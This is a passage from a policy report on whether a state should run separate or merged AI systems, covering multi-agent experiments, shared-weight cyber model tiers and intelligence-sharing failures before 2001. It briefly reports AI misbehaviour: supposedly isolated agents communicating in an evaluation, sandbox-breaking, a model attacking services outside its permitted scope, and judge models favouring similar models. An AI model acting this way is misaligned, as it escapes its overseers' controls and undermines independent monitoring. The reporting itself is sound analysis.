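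Work on robots shows a similar pattern. In 2023 Google DeepMind and partner laboratories pooled data from 22 types of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project. They trained *policies*, models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Where a laboratory had little data of its own, a small policy trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratory's own method. Where data was plentiful, the small policy did worse than one trained for that robot alone. A policy with 55 billion parameters made up most or all of that loss. It had also learned from web images and text, so its size may not be the only reason.

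### Conditions for joint training, and secret data

Joint training helps most when functions use related skills, when at least one of them has little data, and when the model is large enough to hold both. Tax collection and benefit payments might meet all three conditions, since both involve household incomes, official forms and detailed rules. Bank supervision and military planning mostly share reading, writing and general reasoning, which a good base model already has, so training that model on both together would probably add little.

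A state can get much of the transfer between domains by fine-tuning a separate version of one base model for each domain. The versions can be deployed separately, although they still share a base. *Towards Graph Foundation Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with data about networks, such as social connections and molecules. After being tuned to a domain, its general model matched or beat expert models built for that domain.

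All these experiments used public or purpose-made data, so they are only indirect evidence about intelligence reports or bank inspection files. Such documents are probably rare in pre-training data. If they behave like the puzzles and tables in the study by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, training on other domains will not replace examples from the function itself. Few agencies could do without a shared base. Even the Florida health system, with 15 billion tokens of notes a year, would need almost ten years to reach the 144 billion tokens at which training from scratch first did better in the language experiments.

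Joint training also creates a secrecy problem. A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them to users, so a model trained on both military plans and bank inspections would be safe only for staff cleared to see both. Separate models avoid this problem, and each can still learn from all public data. A state that trains separate models therefore gives up only the transfer between secret collections. None of these studies measured this transfer, and the language results suggest that it could be positive in one direction and negative in the other. A government could measure it by training small joint and separate models inside a secure facility. It should test more than one size, because a small model may exaggerate the interference.

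## Experiments on dividing work among several AI agents

Systems that a state keeps separate must still work together on some tasks. Researchers have measured how this separation affects performance by comparing one AI agent that has all the information with a team of agents that exchange messages, both given the same task. In some experiments, every agent can see the whole task and the team divides only the work. In others, each agent has facts that the rest lack, which is closer to a state whose military planning system cannot read bank inspection files.

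Coordinating several agents takes extra work and can introduce errors. Each agent has to read the background again, and some agents wait while others finish. Agents leave out part of what they know when they send messages. Two agents may make conflicting decisions, and agents may accept another's mistake as an established fact.

### The same budget on different tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task suite and team structure, giving each the same instructions, tools and budget of reasoning tokens. In *independent* teams, the agents worked alone and a final step combined their answers without checking them. In *centralised* teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked the results. In *decentralised* teams, all the agents debated with one another. The table shows average success rates in per cent, some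 calculated from the relative changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in a game | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Financial analysis suited teams of agents because its parts were largely independent. One agent could read news and regulations, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. Every team did badly at planning in the building game Minecraft. A single agent made a piece of wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another (although every agent could already see it)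 and the crafting to a third. Because the token budget was fixed, the messages between agents also left fewer tokens for planning.

Even when teams succeeded as often as single agents, they worked less efficiently. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a decentralised team 26.1 and a centralised team 27.7. Per token, centralised teams had about a third as many successes. That is possible under a matched budget only if the budget left out some of the text, presumably messages and repeated background. Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of turns T that n agents need:

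T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The estimate is about 24 turns for three agents and 69 for six, so a state that went from three systems to six on one task would need nearly three times as many turns.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. If they are right, better models will make dividing a task less attractive. The threshold fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task suite in software repair and terminal work, but decentralised teams still gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. After a correction for having only six task suites, the single agent's score still predicted success, but mostly because easy tasks are easy for single agents and teams alike. The interaction between that score and team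 size, which is the evidence for a threshold, did not hold up after the correction.

In the same study, independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Independent teams also amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers, so they are less alarming for separated systems than they sound.

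Teams with a lead agent did no better than teams without one, which is the most useful result for a state that wants to avoid a single controller. Centralised teams succeeded on 46.3 per cent of tasks overall and decentralised teams on 47.7 per cent. Three ministries could probably let their systems exchange messages directly without putting one system in charge. However, the agents in these debates could read one another's arguments freely, which secrecy rules would often forbid.

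### More agents or more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a larger gain. In the company's Research product, a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the searchers scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. The team was able to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the list, a task the single agent failed because it searched slowly.

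The team also used more tokens. According to Anthropic, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On a separate test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Much of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore come from using more tokens, but Anthropic did not compare the two at equal token use, which would settle this. Searching in parallel did cut the time needed for complex research by up to 90 per cent.

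Early versions of the product also wasted work. Given a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The lead agent also had to wait for the slowest searcher before continuing. Anthropic advises against using teams of agents for tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it considers most programming a poor fit.

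A large proportional increase in tokens can still amount to a small sum of money. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the model Llama-4 with OpenManus, an agent system built on it, in simulated conversations with patients. With medical instructions and tools, OpenManus diagnosed 60.3 per cent of cases correctly and Llama-4 alone 51.4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenManus used 168,957 tokens per case instead of 14,576, and took 68.9 seconds instead of 32.2. If the gain is real, each additional correct diagnosis took about 1.7 million extra tokens. Even at $25 per million, the output price of Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $43, which a hospital might be happy to pay. A benefits agency would be less willing to pay 12 times as much for routine letters.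 The two setups differed in tools and instructions as well as in the number of steps, so the comparison cannot show how much of the cost comes from dividing the work.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites that result and reports a better one for Doctorina, a medical product that divides consultations among several components. In 150 invented Polish cases, Doctorina diagnosed 82.0 per cent correctly, against 78.7 per cent for Kimi K3 and 74.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5. Opus scored slightly higher on treatment. Doctorina's components ran on OpenAI models from 2025, so older models that divided the work evidently kept up with newer ones working alone. But several of the researchers work for the company behind Doctorina, the reviewers could see which system had produced each answer, and the standalone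 models got only a one-line instruction to act as a doctor. Careful instructions to a single model might have closed the gap in diagnosis.

Adding agents eventually takes more resources than the benefits justify. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use rose with every agent added.

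### What messages leave out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let C be all the information about a task, M a message written from it, and Pₑ(X) the lowest possible chance of error for a reader who has only X. Then

Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M)

Having C cannot be worse than having only M, because someone who has C could write M and then do whatever the reader of M would have done.

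The two sides are equal if the message contains everything that matters for the answer. A supervision system may hold a million loan records, but if the army only needs to know whether one bank will open tomorrow, a short message may lose almost nothing. The inequality also assumes that the single agent makes good use of C. Models often overlook facts in long documents, so a team whose members each read less may do better.

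Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent, agents working in sequence 37.6 and debating agents 38.0. The teams did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. At larger budgets, the single agent was either the best or statistically level with the best. The budget excluded prompts, so the messages an agent read from others did not count towards it, which favoured the teams. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better, though a stronger single agent also makes fewer mistakes for a team to correct.

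What agents tell each other can matter more than how much they say. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), two agents each know the type of one connector and have to predict whether the connectors fit together. Each alone puts the chance at 50 per cent. Exchanging only these estimates leaves them at 50 per cent, but exchanging the connector types would settle the question. Ministries that share only risk scores could fail in the same way. For example, bank supervisors might know which bank is about to close, while the army knows which bank pays its fuel supplier. Both may report a low risk, and they would discover the danger only by sharing the bank's name.

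In another example, one agent has an error code and another has the manual. If the first agent can ask about its code, the second can reply with only the relevant entry. If the second agent must send a single message without first receiving a question, it has to cover every possible code. Asking first reduces the amount of text sent but adds a round of waiting.

Agents can also exchange the right facts and still fail to use them. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent held part of the data, and the team had to compute an answer from all of it. The agents found suitable patterns for passing messages but often combined the information incorrectly, and their results collapsed as tasks got harder and teams got larger.

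*TeamGym* (2026) offers a way to find the source of such losses, using legal, financial, medical and software cases. It tests one model given all the key facts, several agents each given some of the facts, and the same agents given long documents that contain their facts. The gap between the first two results is the loss from communication, and the gap between the last two is the loss from failing to find facts in documents. A ministry could reduce the second loss with better search tools, without merging systems. A government could run this test on its own past cases before deciding whether to connect two systems.

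### Agents that must keep secrets

Most of these agents could share any information, whereas separated government systems would often have to withhold some. *PAC-BENCH* (2026) tests agents that have to finish a joint task under privacy rules. When the rules bound only one agent, 58 per cent of its messages contained questions, and the other agent answered without asking any. When the rules bound both, more than half of each agent's messages contained questions, and the agents took longer to agree and sometimes never fully did.

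One-way restrictions may therefore be much less burdensome than mutual ones. A state could let its benefits system answer the military system's questions, such as how many people in a region receive payments, while the military system reveals only what it must in order to ask them. However, the benefits office could still infer military plans from the questions, for example if they suddenly focused on one border region.

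*MAGPIE* (2025) also tests whether agents can recognise a secret. In one version, each agent's instructions list its private facts and tell it to complete the task without revealing them, even after many rounds of conversation. In another, the agent has to judge for itself which facts are private. Official secrecy labels resemble the first version, but many harmful disclosures come from facts that nobody labelled. Telling an agent to keep a secret is also weak protection, since the agent still has the secret and sharing it might help it reach its goal. A filter between systems could block labelled facts regardless of what the agent decides, but it would sometimes stop a message that the other side needs.

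### Mistakes that spread between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, catalogues how teams of AI agents fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the collection contains more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven software frameworks, sorted into 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an analysis of just over 200 records in which poor specification, such as ambiguous instructions or roles, accounted for 42 per cent of failures, misalignment between agents for 37 per cent and inadequate checking for 21 per cent.

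These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often teams fail. A single agent can also receive vague instructions or skip a check, so the 37 per cent is the part most clearly due to dividing the work. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these problems, because a team of capable members can still fail if it is badly organised. This is plausible for unclear responsibilities, but a better model may well ask about an ambiguous instruction instead of guessing.

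*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from teams of agents that forecast prediction market outcomes. In one, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found real evidence. In another, criticism from the majority suppressed a correct minority view. In the third, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. Three cases cannot show how common such errors are, but the first error could also occur in government. If a supervision system reports that it found no sign of fraud at a bank, a military system might treat the bank as safe even though the supervision system had received no data. Messages between systems should therefore include how much evidence supports a conclusion.

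### Five exchanges between three systems

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a large bank, and separate systems for bank supervision, military planning and benefit payments have to respond. The supervision system asks the military system whether the attack is foreign. The military system answers and asks which defence suppliers use the bank. The supervision system then tells the benefits system which accounts are frozen. The benefits system replies with the number of payments due tomorrow and asks to send them through another bank. The supervision system then sends the military system a plan that covers both the benefits and the suppliers. Each of the five messages has to arrive before the next system can start.

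OpenManus needed about 69 seconds for one patient, so this example uses 69 seconds for each step. The 10 minutes it allows for a human approval is only an assumption. A merged system with all the data might finish in one step.

| Arrangement | AI time | Approval time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, no approval | 1 min 9 s | none | 1 min 9 s |
| Separate, no approval | 5 min 45 s | none | 5 min 45 s |
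| Merged, one approval of the final plan | 1 min 9 s | 10 min | 11 min 9 s |
| Separate, one approval of the final plan | 5 min 45 s | 10 min | 15 min 45 s |
| Separate, approval of every message | 5 min 45 s | 50 min | 55 min 45 s |

Separation alone adds 4 minutes 36 seconds, or less if the merged system also has to work through several steps. Requiring approval for every message adds 50 minutes. If the AI became ten times faster, the arrangement with approvals would still take more than 50 minutes, as Amdahl's law predicts.

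The human checks thus cause most of the delay, and a state can change them without merging its systems. Officials could approve routine kinds of message in advance, such as the number of payments due, and review only those that disclose secrets or trigger action. If two of the five messages need review, the total time falls to 25 minutes 45 seconds. However, an attacker who controls one system could disguise a harmful request as a routine message to avoid review.

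The remaining minutes matter only for some tasks. A delay of a quarter of an hour is acceptable for benefits due tomorrow, but an automated defence against an attack that spreads in seconds has no time for even one exchange.

### Work that divides cheaply

Several agents can divide work with little overhead when they can do the parts at the same time and each part produces a short result that others can check, as in researching a company's filings, news and operations. Dividing work goes badly when every step changes what the next step needs, as in the Minecraft plans, or when several agents keep altering the same thing, as in much programming. This pattern agrees with the theory of nearly decomposable systems.

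A state's functions are already divided in a way that the experiments are not. The experimenters begin with one task and split it, while most benefit claims never involve the army at all. Let s be the share of tasks that need more than one system, and r the cost of a joint task relative to the same task in a merged system. If tasks are otherwise alike, the average cost rises by

s × (r − 1)

Measured in tokens, r is about 3.1 for centralised teams, based on Kim and colleagues' figures. Separation therefore raises total token use by about 2 per cent if 1 per cent of tasks cross a boundary, and by about 105 per cent if half of them do during a crisis. A state could sustain the higher use for a few weeks if it had enough spare computing power and the systems stayed accurate under the load.

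The value of r for real government systems is a guess, because the agents in most of these tests had the same owner and often the same base model. The test agents most resemble separate deployments, which would normally have stricter limits on what they share. Separate operators might use incompatible formats, distrust one another's reports or argue over who pays, any of which would raise r. Engineers could lower r by designing fixed message formats for the exchanges they expect.

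There is especially little evidence on teams that combine different models. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such teams on web research, mixing models of different strengths or from different companies. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points above them, mostly because of their stronger member. Some of the centralised teams' shortfall must come from using weaker models, so a fair test for a state would combine equally capable models from different vendors.

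None of the teams faced a real emergency either, with an opponent feeding them false data, a failing network or officials who disagreed about what to do. Such conditions could make messages between agents slower and less reliable, which favours a merged system. They could also corrupt the merged system, on which everything would depend, and tests that score only speed and accuracy on genuine data don't measure how well a design withstands that.

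## How general models are sold and deployed across functions

Many commercial AI products share a base model, as the agents in many of those experiments did. A developer sells one general model to customers with very different jobs and limits who can use any dangerous abilities it has. Cybersecurity has the best-documented cases, because the ability to find software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them.

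### One model at several access levels

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted for Mythos users. When a Fable user asked about a restricted topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, kept the arrangement, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the two models have identical weights.

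In November, Anthropic replaced both with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic sells both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The products differ in their *classifiers*, programs that screen requests, so Anthropic can change which requests each product blocks without training a second model.

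The two products also share many weaknesses. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. If a bank used Fable and a defence ministry used Mythos, an impostor might exploit that tendency in both.

A customer can also use the restricted version indirectly. Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos and is open to every customer with an enterprise contract, including those Anthropic has not approved for direct access. For those customers, limits on what the product can do partly replace vetting.

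OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue gives them general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual filters on cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further.

OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. Sol did so 1.5 per cent of the time with its normal filters and 2.0 per cent with Daybreak Blue, compared with 95.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol was also trained to refuse such requests. A developer can therefore place a limit in the weights, where it applies to every customer, or in the software around them, where it can differ between customers.

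The extra training changed how readily the model complied with requests much more than its skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder attack test with the standard limit on steps, Sol did best and used fewer tokens.

OpenAI followed a similar plan with its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Ordinary customers received it without its most advanced cybersecurity functions. A small group of testers had full access, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government. Astra also runs *dots*, the always-on agents that OpenAI (2026) introduced later that month, so an office assistant and a government security tool may depend on the same model.

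In November OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws and stay within the limits that researchers set. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls it an Astra model, which would mean that it shares a base with Astra. On one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 per cent of the tasks and Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably had about 20. It attacked services outside its permitted scope in 0.07 per cent of tests, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Specialised training may therefore be valuable partly because it makes a model more obedient, which matters to a state as much as skill does.

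In July, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) described a model made by fine-tuning Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small and cheap general model, to find and repair flaws, so its weights must differ from those of the ordinary version. For the September release, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* describes two variants with a "shared core". The Cyber variant has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users, such as government authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. Google does not say whether it also fine-tuned this variant's weights.

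| Ordinary product | Restricted product | Relation between their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | the same model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol through Daybreak Blue | the same model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber | trained further from Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | trained for security work, reportedly from Astra |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | fine-tuned from 3.5 Flash |
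| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | shared core, details undisclosed |

Google also attributes part of the improvement in coding and reasoning across both 3.8 variants to cybersecurity training. If so, this is a commercial example of transfer, and it gives developers a reason to teach the general model a skill they then have to restrict. But Google changed several things at once and has published no comparison that isolates the effect of the security training.

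Developers sometimes hold back an ability itself. While training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited the model's progress in some kinds of AI research, such as speeding up the programs that run on AI chips. The company says related abilities, including coding, did not suffer, according to Help Net Security. A state could similarly ask for a model for administering benefits that has weaker military abilities, though abilities that overlap heavily with ordinary office work would be harder to hold back.

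### Specialist products and cheaper models

Many companies that sell AI for one profession buy the underlying model from someone else. The consultation system Doctorina runs on OpenAI's models, and the legal AI company Harvey started with OpenAI's models before adding Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. These companies add instructions, documents, tests and knowledge of their customers. A company that can switch suppliers gives a government some protection if one model fails or is withdrawn.

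The developers also sell their own applications. Google's security agent CodeMender can call 3.5 Flash Cyber up to five times on a problem and combine the results in one report. Google also offers ordinary business customers a version that uses its general models. Korinek and Vipra identify this kind of vertical integration as a concern for competition. The company that supplies a specialist vendor's model can also be that vendor's main rival.

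Some customers use smaller models for routine work, usually from the same developer. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic recommends starting with Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks, moving up to Fable or Mythos for the hardest and down to Claude Sonnet or Haiku for easy ones. Fable can also hand simple jobs to the smaller models itself. The possible savings are large, since Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, less than a tenth of Fable's price.

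When an office uses this kind of routing, one company trains all the models, often with overlapping data and methods, and one model may direct the rest. The models are therefore less separate than their different weights make them seem. The arrangement saves money, but it doesn't give the office a second supplier.

### Why large companies keep their advantage

A shared base model would give its developer little lasting power if any competitor could make an equally good one. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expect competitors to learn the techniques, because patents and secrecy rarely keep rivals out for long. They locate the advantage in *complementary assets*, the economist David Teece's term for the other things a company needs in order to profit from an invention. Their paper discusses six:

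- computing facilities for training
- the means to serve a model to many users
- safety and governance procedures
- influence over the tests by which buyers judge models
- large collections of data that are not public
- feedback from users, which improves the model and attracts more users

Success with one asset can help a company acquire more of another. More users bring more feedback, and revenue pays for more computing. Azoulay and colleagues therefore predict that a few developers will dominate foundation models and that newcomers will mostly be limited to building applications on top of them, much as small companies write apps for phones that Apple and Google control.

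The restricted cybersecurity products fit this account. OpenAI checks customers' identities and collects legal declarations before admitting them to Daybreak, then monitors their use. A new company would need a similar programme to sell a comparable model responsibly. OpenAI can reuse its programme for biology or defence at little extra cost, which creates economies of scope that don't depend on how models learn.

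Separating deployments affects user feedback more than any other asset. A ministry that isolates its deployment and shares no records contributes nothing to the next version of the model. It still benefits from what the developer learns from other customers, so it loses little by withholding its own data. If most large customers did the same, the developer's advantage from feedback would shrink.

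The prediction of concentration is based on older industries, such as disk drives and typesetting, and Azoulay and colleagues do not estimate how strong each asset is in AI. Korinek and Vipra's count of vendors is some evidence that new firms could still enter the market in 2024. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that concentration might be avoided if a technology giant released its models openly to weaken its rivals, as Meta said it would, though they doubted that such a policy would last. Open weights would be valuable to a state because it could run a second base model without paying to train one.

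### What adoption figures measure

Independent surveys confirm that people in many kinds of work use general AI tools. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports a nationally representative US survey from late 2024, in which nearly 40 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 23 per cent of workers had used it for their jobs in the previous week. Use has very likely grown since. The pattern across occupations resembled the early spread of the personal computer. That comparison is helpful for a government because armies and tax offices bought computers of the same design without connecting them or pooling their files.

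The survey counts users, so it cannot show whether they chose a general tool because it was cheaper to make. Price, bundling and subsidy also affect popularity. Anthropic includes some Fable use in its ordinary subscriptions and gave subscribers extra use when version 5.2 came out. Google sells Gemini 3.8 Flash at an introductory price and puts it into products people already use, including Search and Sheets.

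Developers may also sell one model widely because they lack the chips or staff to train a second, or because they want to do safety testing only once. The products on sale are good evidence that sharing weights across uses is commercially attractive. To measure how much economies of scope contribute, an economist would need the developers' full costs and a specialised model of equal quality for comparison.

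### What separate deployments still protect

A state that runs a separate, sealed copy of a general model for each function can keep each function's data apart and shut down one copy while the others continue. Some monitoring can also stay local. Anthropic is testing a system that checks for misuse within a customer's own infrastructure, and its first users include the hedge fund Bridgewater and the payments company Stripe.

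These boundaries need checking because METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another.

Sealed copies of a model share its safety evidence as well as its weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) concludes that the model is unlikely to reach dangerous capability levels, based on test results for Gemini 3.7 Flash and the small difference between the two. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but a mistake in the earlier assessment would carry over to the consumer app, the business platform and the programming tools that use the newer model. Frequent updates add to the risk. Google released three versions of Flash in about six weeks, and a state that installed each one everywhere at once would have no older copy to fall back on.

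Using models from different developers offers more protection against shared errors, but less than their separate ownership suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

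*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for the fact that two good models will often agree simply because both are right. Its measure has the form

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is how often the models agree and E is how often they would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose that two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. With unrelated mistakes, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and would share a wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent, so E is about 0.653. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42. The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option. It too found that mistakes became more similar as models improved, which agrees with the later work on forecasts and simulated markets.

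The same study found that a model used as a judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. This weakens Forethought's proposal that systems from rival projects monitor one another. Developers that want their models to be good monitors might have to deliberately train them differently, and a government could measure how similar two models' mistakes are before choosing them to monitor each other.

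An imperfect second opinion can still be worth having. Suppose that a benefits agency handles a million requests a day, that each of two models is wrong on 5 per cent of them, and that officials review every case where the models disagree. With a correlation of ρ between the two models' errors, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each model. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 2,500 requests. At a correlation of 0.5, an assumed figure, both are wrong on 26,250. For yes-or-no decisions, two wrong answers are always the same, so officials would miss all 26,250. One model alone would make 50,000 mistakes with no warning, so the second model exposes almost half of them. If there were several possible wrong answers and the models shared one 60 per cent of the time, officials would miss 15,750. The agency also has to pay people to review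 47,500 or more disagreements a day, which may cost far more than the second model.

Searches for software flaws give a more practical sign that models differ. Popa and Flynn report that, with the same number of attempts, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed problems in a part of the Chrome browser, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber's 55 included ten that both other models missed. Similarly, Anthropic cites an unnamed security firm as saying that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the bugs Mythos 5.2 found. Both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and running the same model twice would also find some new bugs. Even so, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has worked with Anthropic's models and has also received reports of 81 serious flaws found by OpenAI's. For a task like this, an organisation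 can add a second developer's model without giving up the first.

Similar errors matter less when systems do unrelated jobs. If one model handles both housing benefit and military planning, a mistake in the first does not by itself cause a mistake in the second. Similar errors are more dangerous when the systems check each other's work, respond to the same event or face an attacker who can use the same trick on each of them. A state could therefore accept one base model for routine work in several ministries and pay for a different one where it needs an independent check.

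Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that independence. Some developers train on a competitor's model outputs, as NVIDIA did openly for its contest system, and Anthropic claims that others copy Claude's abilities without permission on an industrial scale. A buyer that wants an independent second model should ask which other models produced its training data, and test the pair on its own cases.

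## Separated institutions in crises: intelligence, military command and banking

Unlike the AI agents in the experiments, intelligence agencies, armed services and banks have had to cooperate in many national emergencies, often under rules that kept them apart. Their history gives a rough idea of how much separation slows a response and what it protects, although people did nearly all of the work.

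### The wall before September 2001

In the 1990s, agents of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) needed an ordinary warrant in criminal cases. To watch foreign spies and international terrorists, they could instead go to a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and show that the target was an agent of a foreign power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Counter-Terrorism Was a ‘Backwater’*, the government limited contact between intelligence agents and prosecutors so that prosecutors could not use FISA's broad powers to build criminal cases. People called this barrier "the wall".

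There were good reasons to fear abuse. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes a covert FBI programme against domestic groups from 1956 to 1971 and spying on political figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. After Congress and journalists exposed these activities, the share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI fell from 84 to 37 per cent.

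The wall contributed to a failure that the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* reconstructs in detail. It concerns Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the later hijackers. On 11 June 2001, staff from the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) met in New York to discuss the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. Between them, the people in the room knew a great deal about Mihdhar:

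- An FBI analyst, whom the Commission calls "Jane", had read reports from the National Security Agency (NSA) that linked him to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East.
- A CIA analyst, "Dave", knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and planned to visit New York, and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles.
- The FBI's criminal investigators knew about the facility from their work on earlier bombings, but not about Mihdhar's link to it.

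Jane showed the investigators photographs of Mihdhar and others, and they asked why the pictures had been taken. She did not pass on the NSA reports, which carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission from an office in the Justice Department. Dave volunteered nothing, and later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

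On 21 August another FBI analyst found the record of Hazmi's flight, and the next day the immigration service confirmed that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Jane drafted a request for a search but did not send it until 28 August. She marked it "Routine", which gave the New York office 30 days to respond. When one of the Cole investigators asked to help, she told him that the wall prevented it. The search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and he asked the Los Angeles office for help on 11 September.

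Much of what the FBI staff believed about the wall was wrong:

| What people believed | What the rules allowed |
|---|---|
| The Justice Department's 1995 procedures kept intelligence agents from sharing with criminal agents | The procedures covered only sharing between agents and prosecutors, and required some of it |
| Criminal agents could never see FISA information | They could see some of it |
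| Criminal agents could not see any intelligence at all | The 1995 procedures did not apply to CIA and NSA information |
| A criminal agent could not search for Mihdhar | He could have done so under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had approved passing its information to him |

The Federation of American Scientists cites a study by the Commission's staff for the point about CIA and NSA information. The NSA put its own restrictions on its reports, so Jane had a real rule to follow in June, but that rule was about asking for permission. Other parts of the failure had little to do with the wall. For instance, nobody asked Dave what he knew, and Jane marked an urgent request as routine although nothing required her to.

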